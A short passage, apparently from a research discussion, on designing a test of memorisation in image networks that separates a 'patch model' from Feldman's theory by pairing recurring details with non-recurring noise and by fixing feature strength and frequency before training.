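For memorisation, the test should include both details that recur in a few new images and noise that never recurs, because the patch model and Feldman's theory make different predictions about them. Researchers would have to measure each feature's strength and the share of examples containing it before training the network under test. Otherwise, they could adjust these quantities afterwards to fit almost any result.
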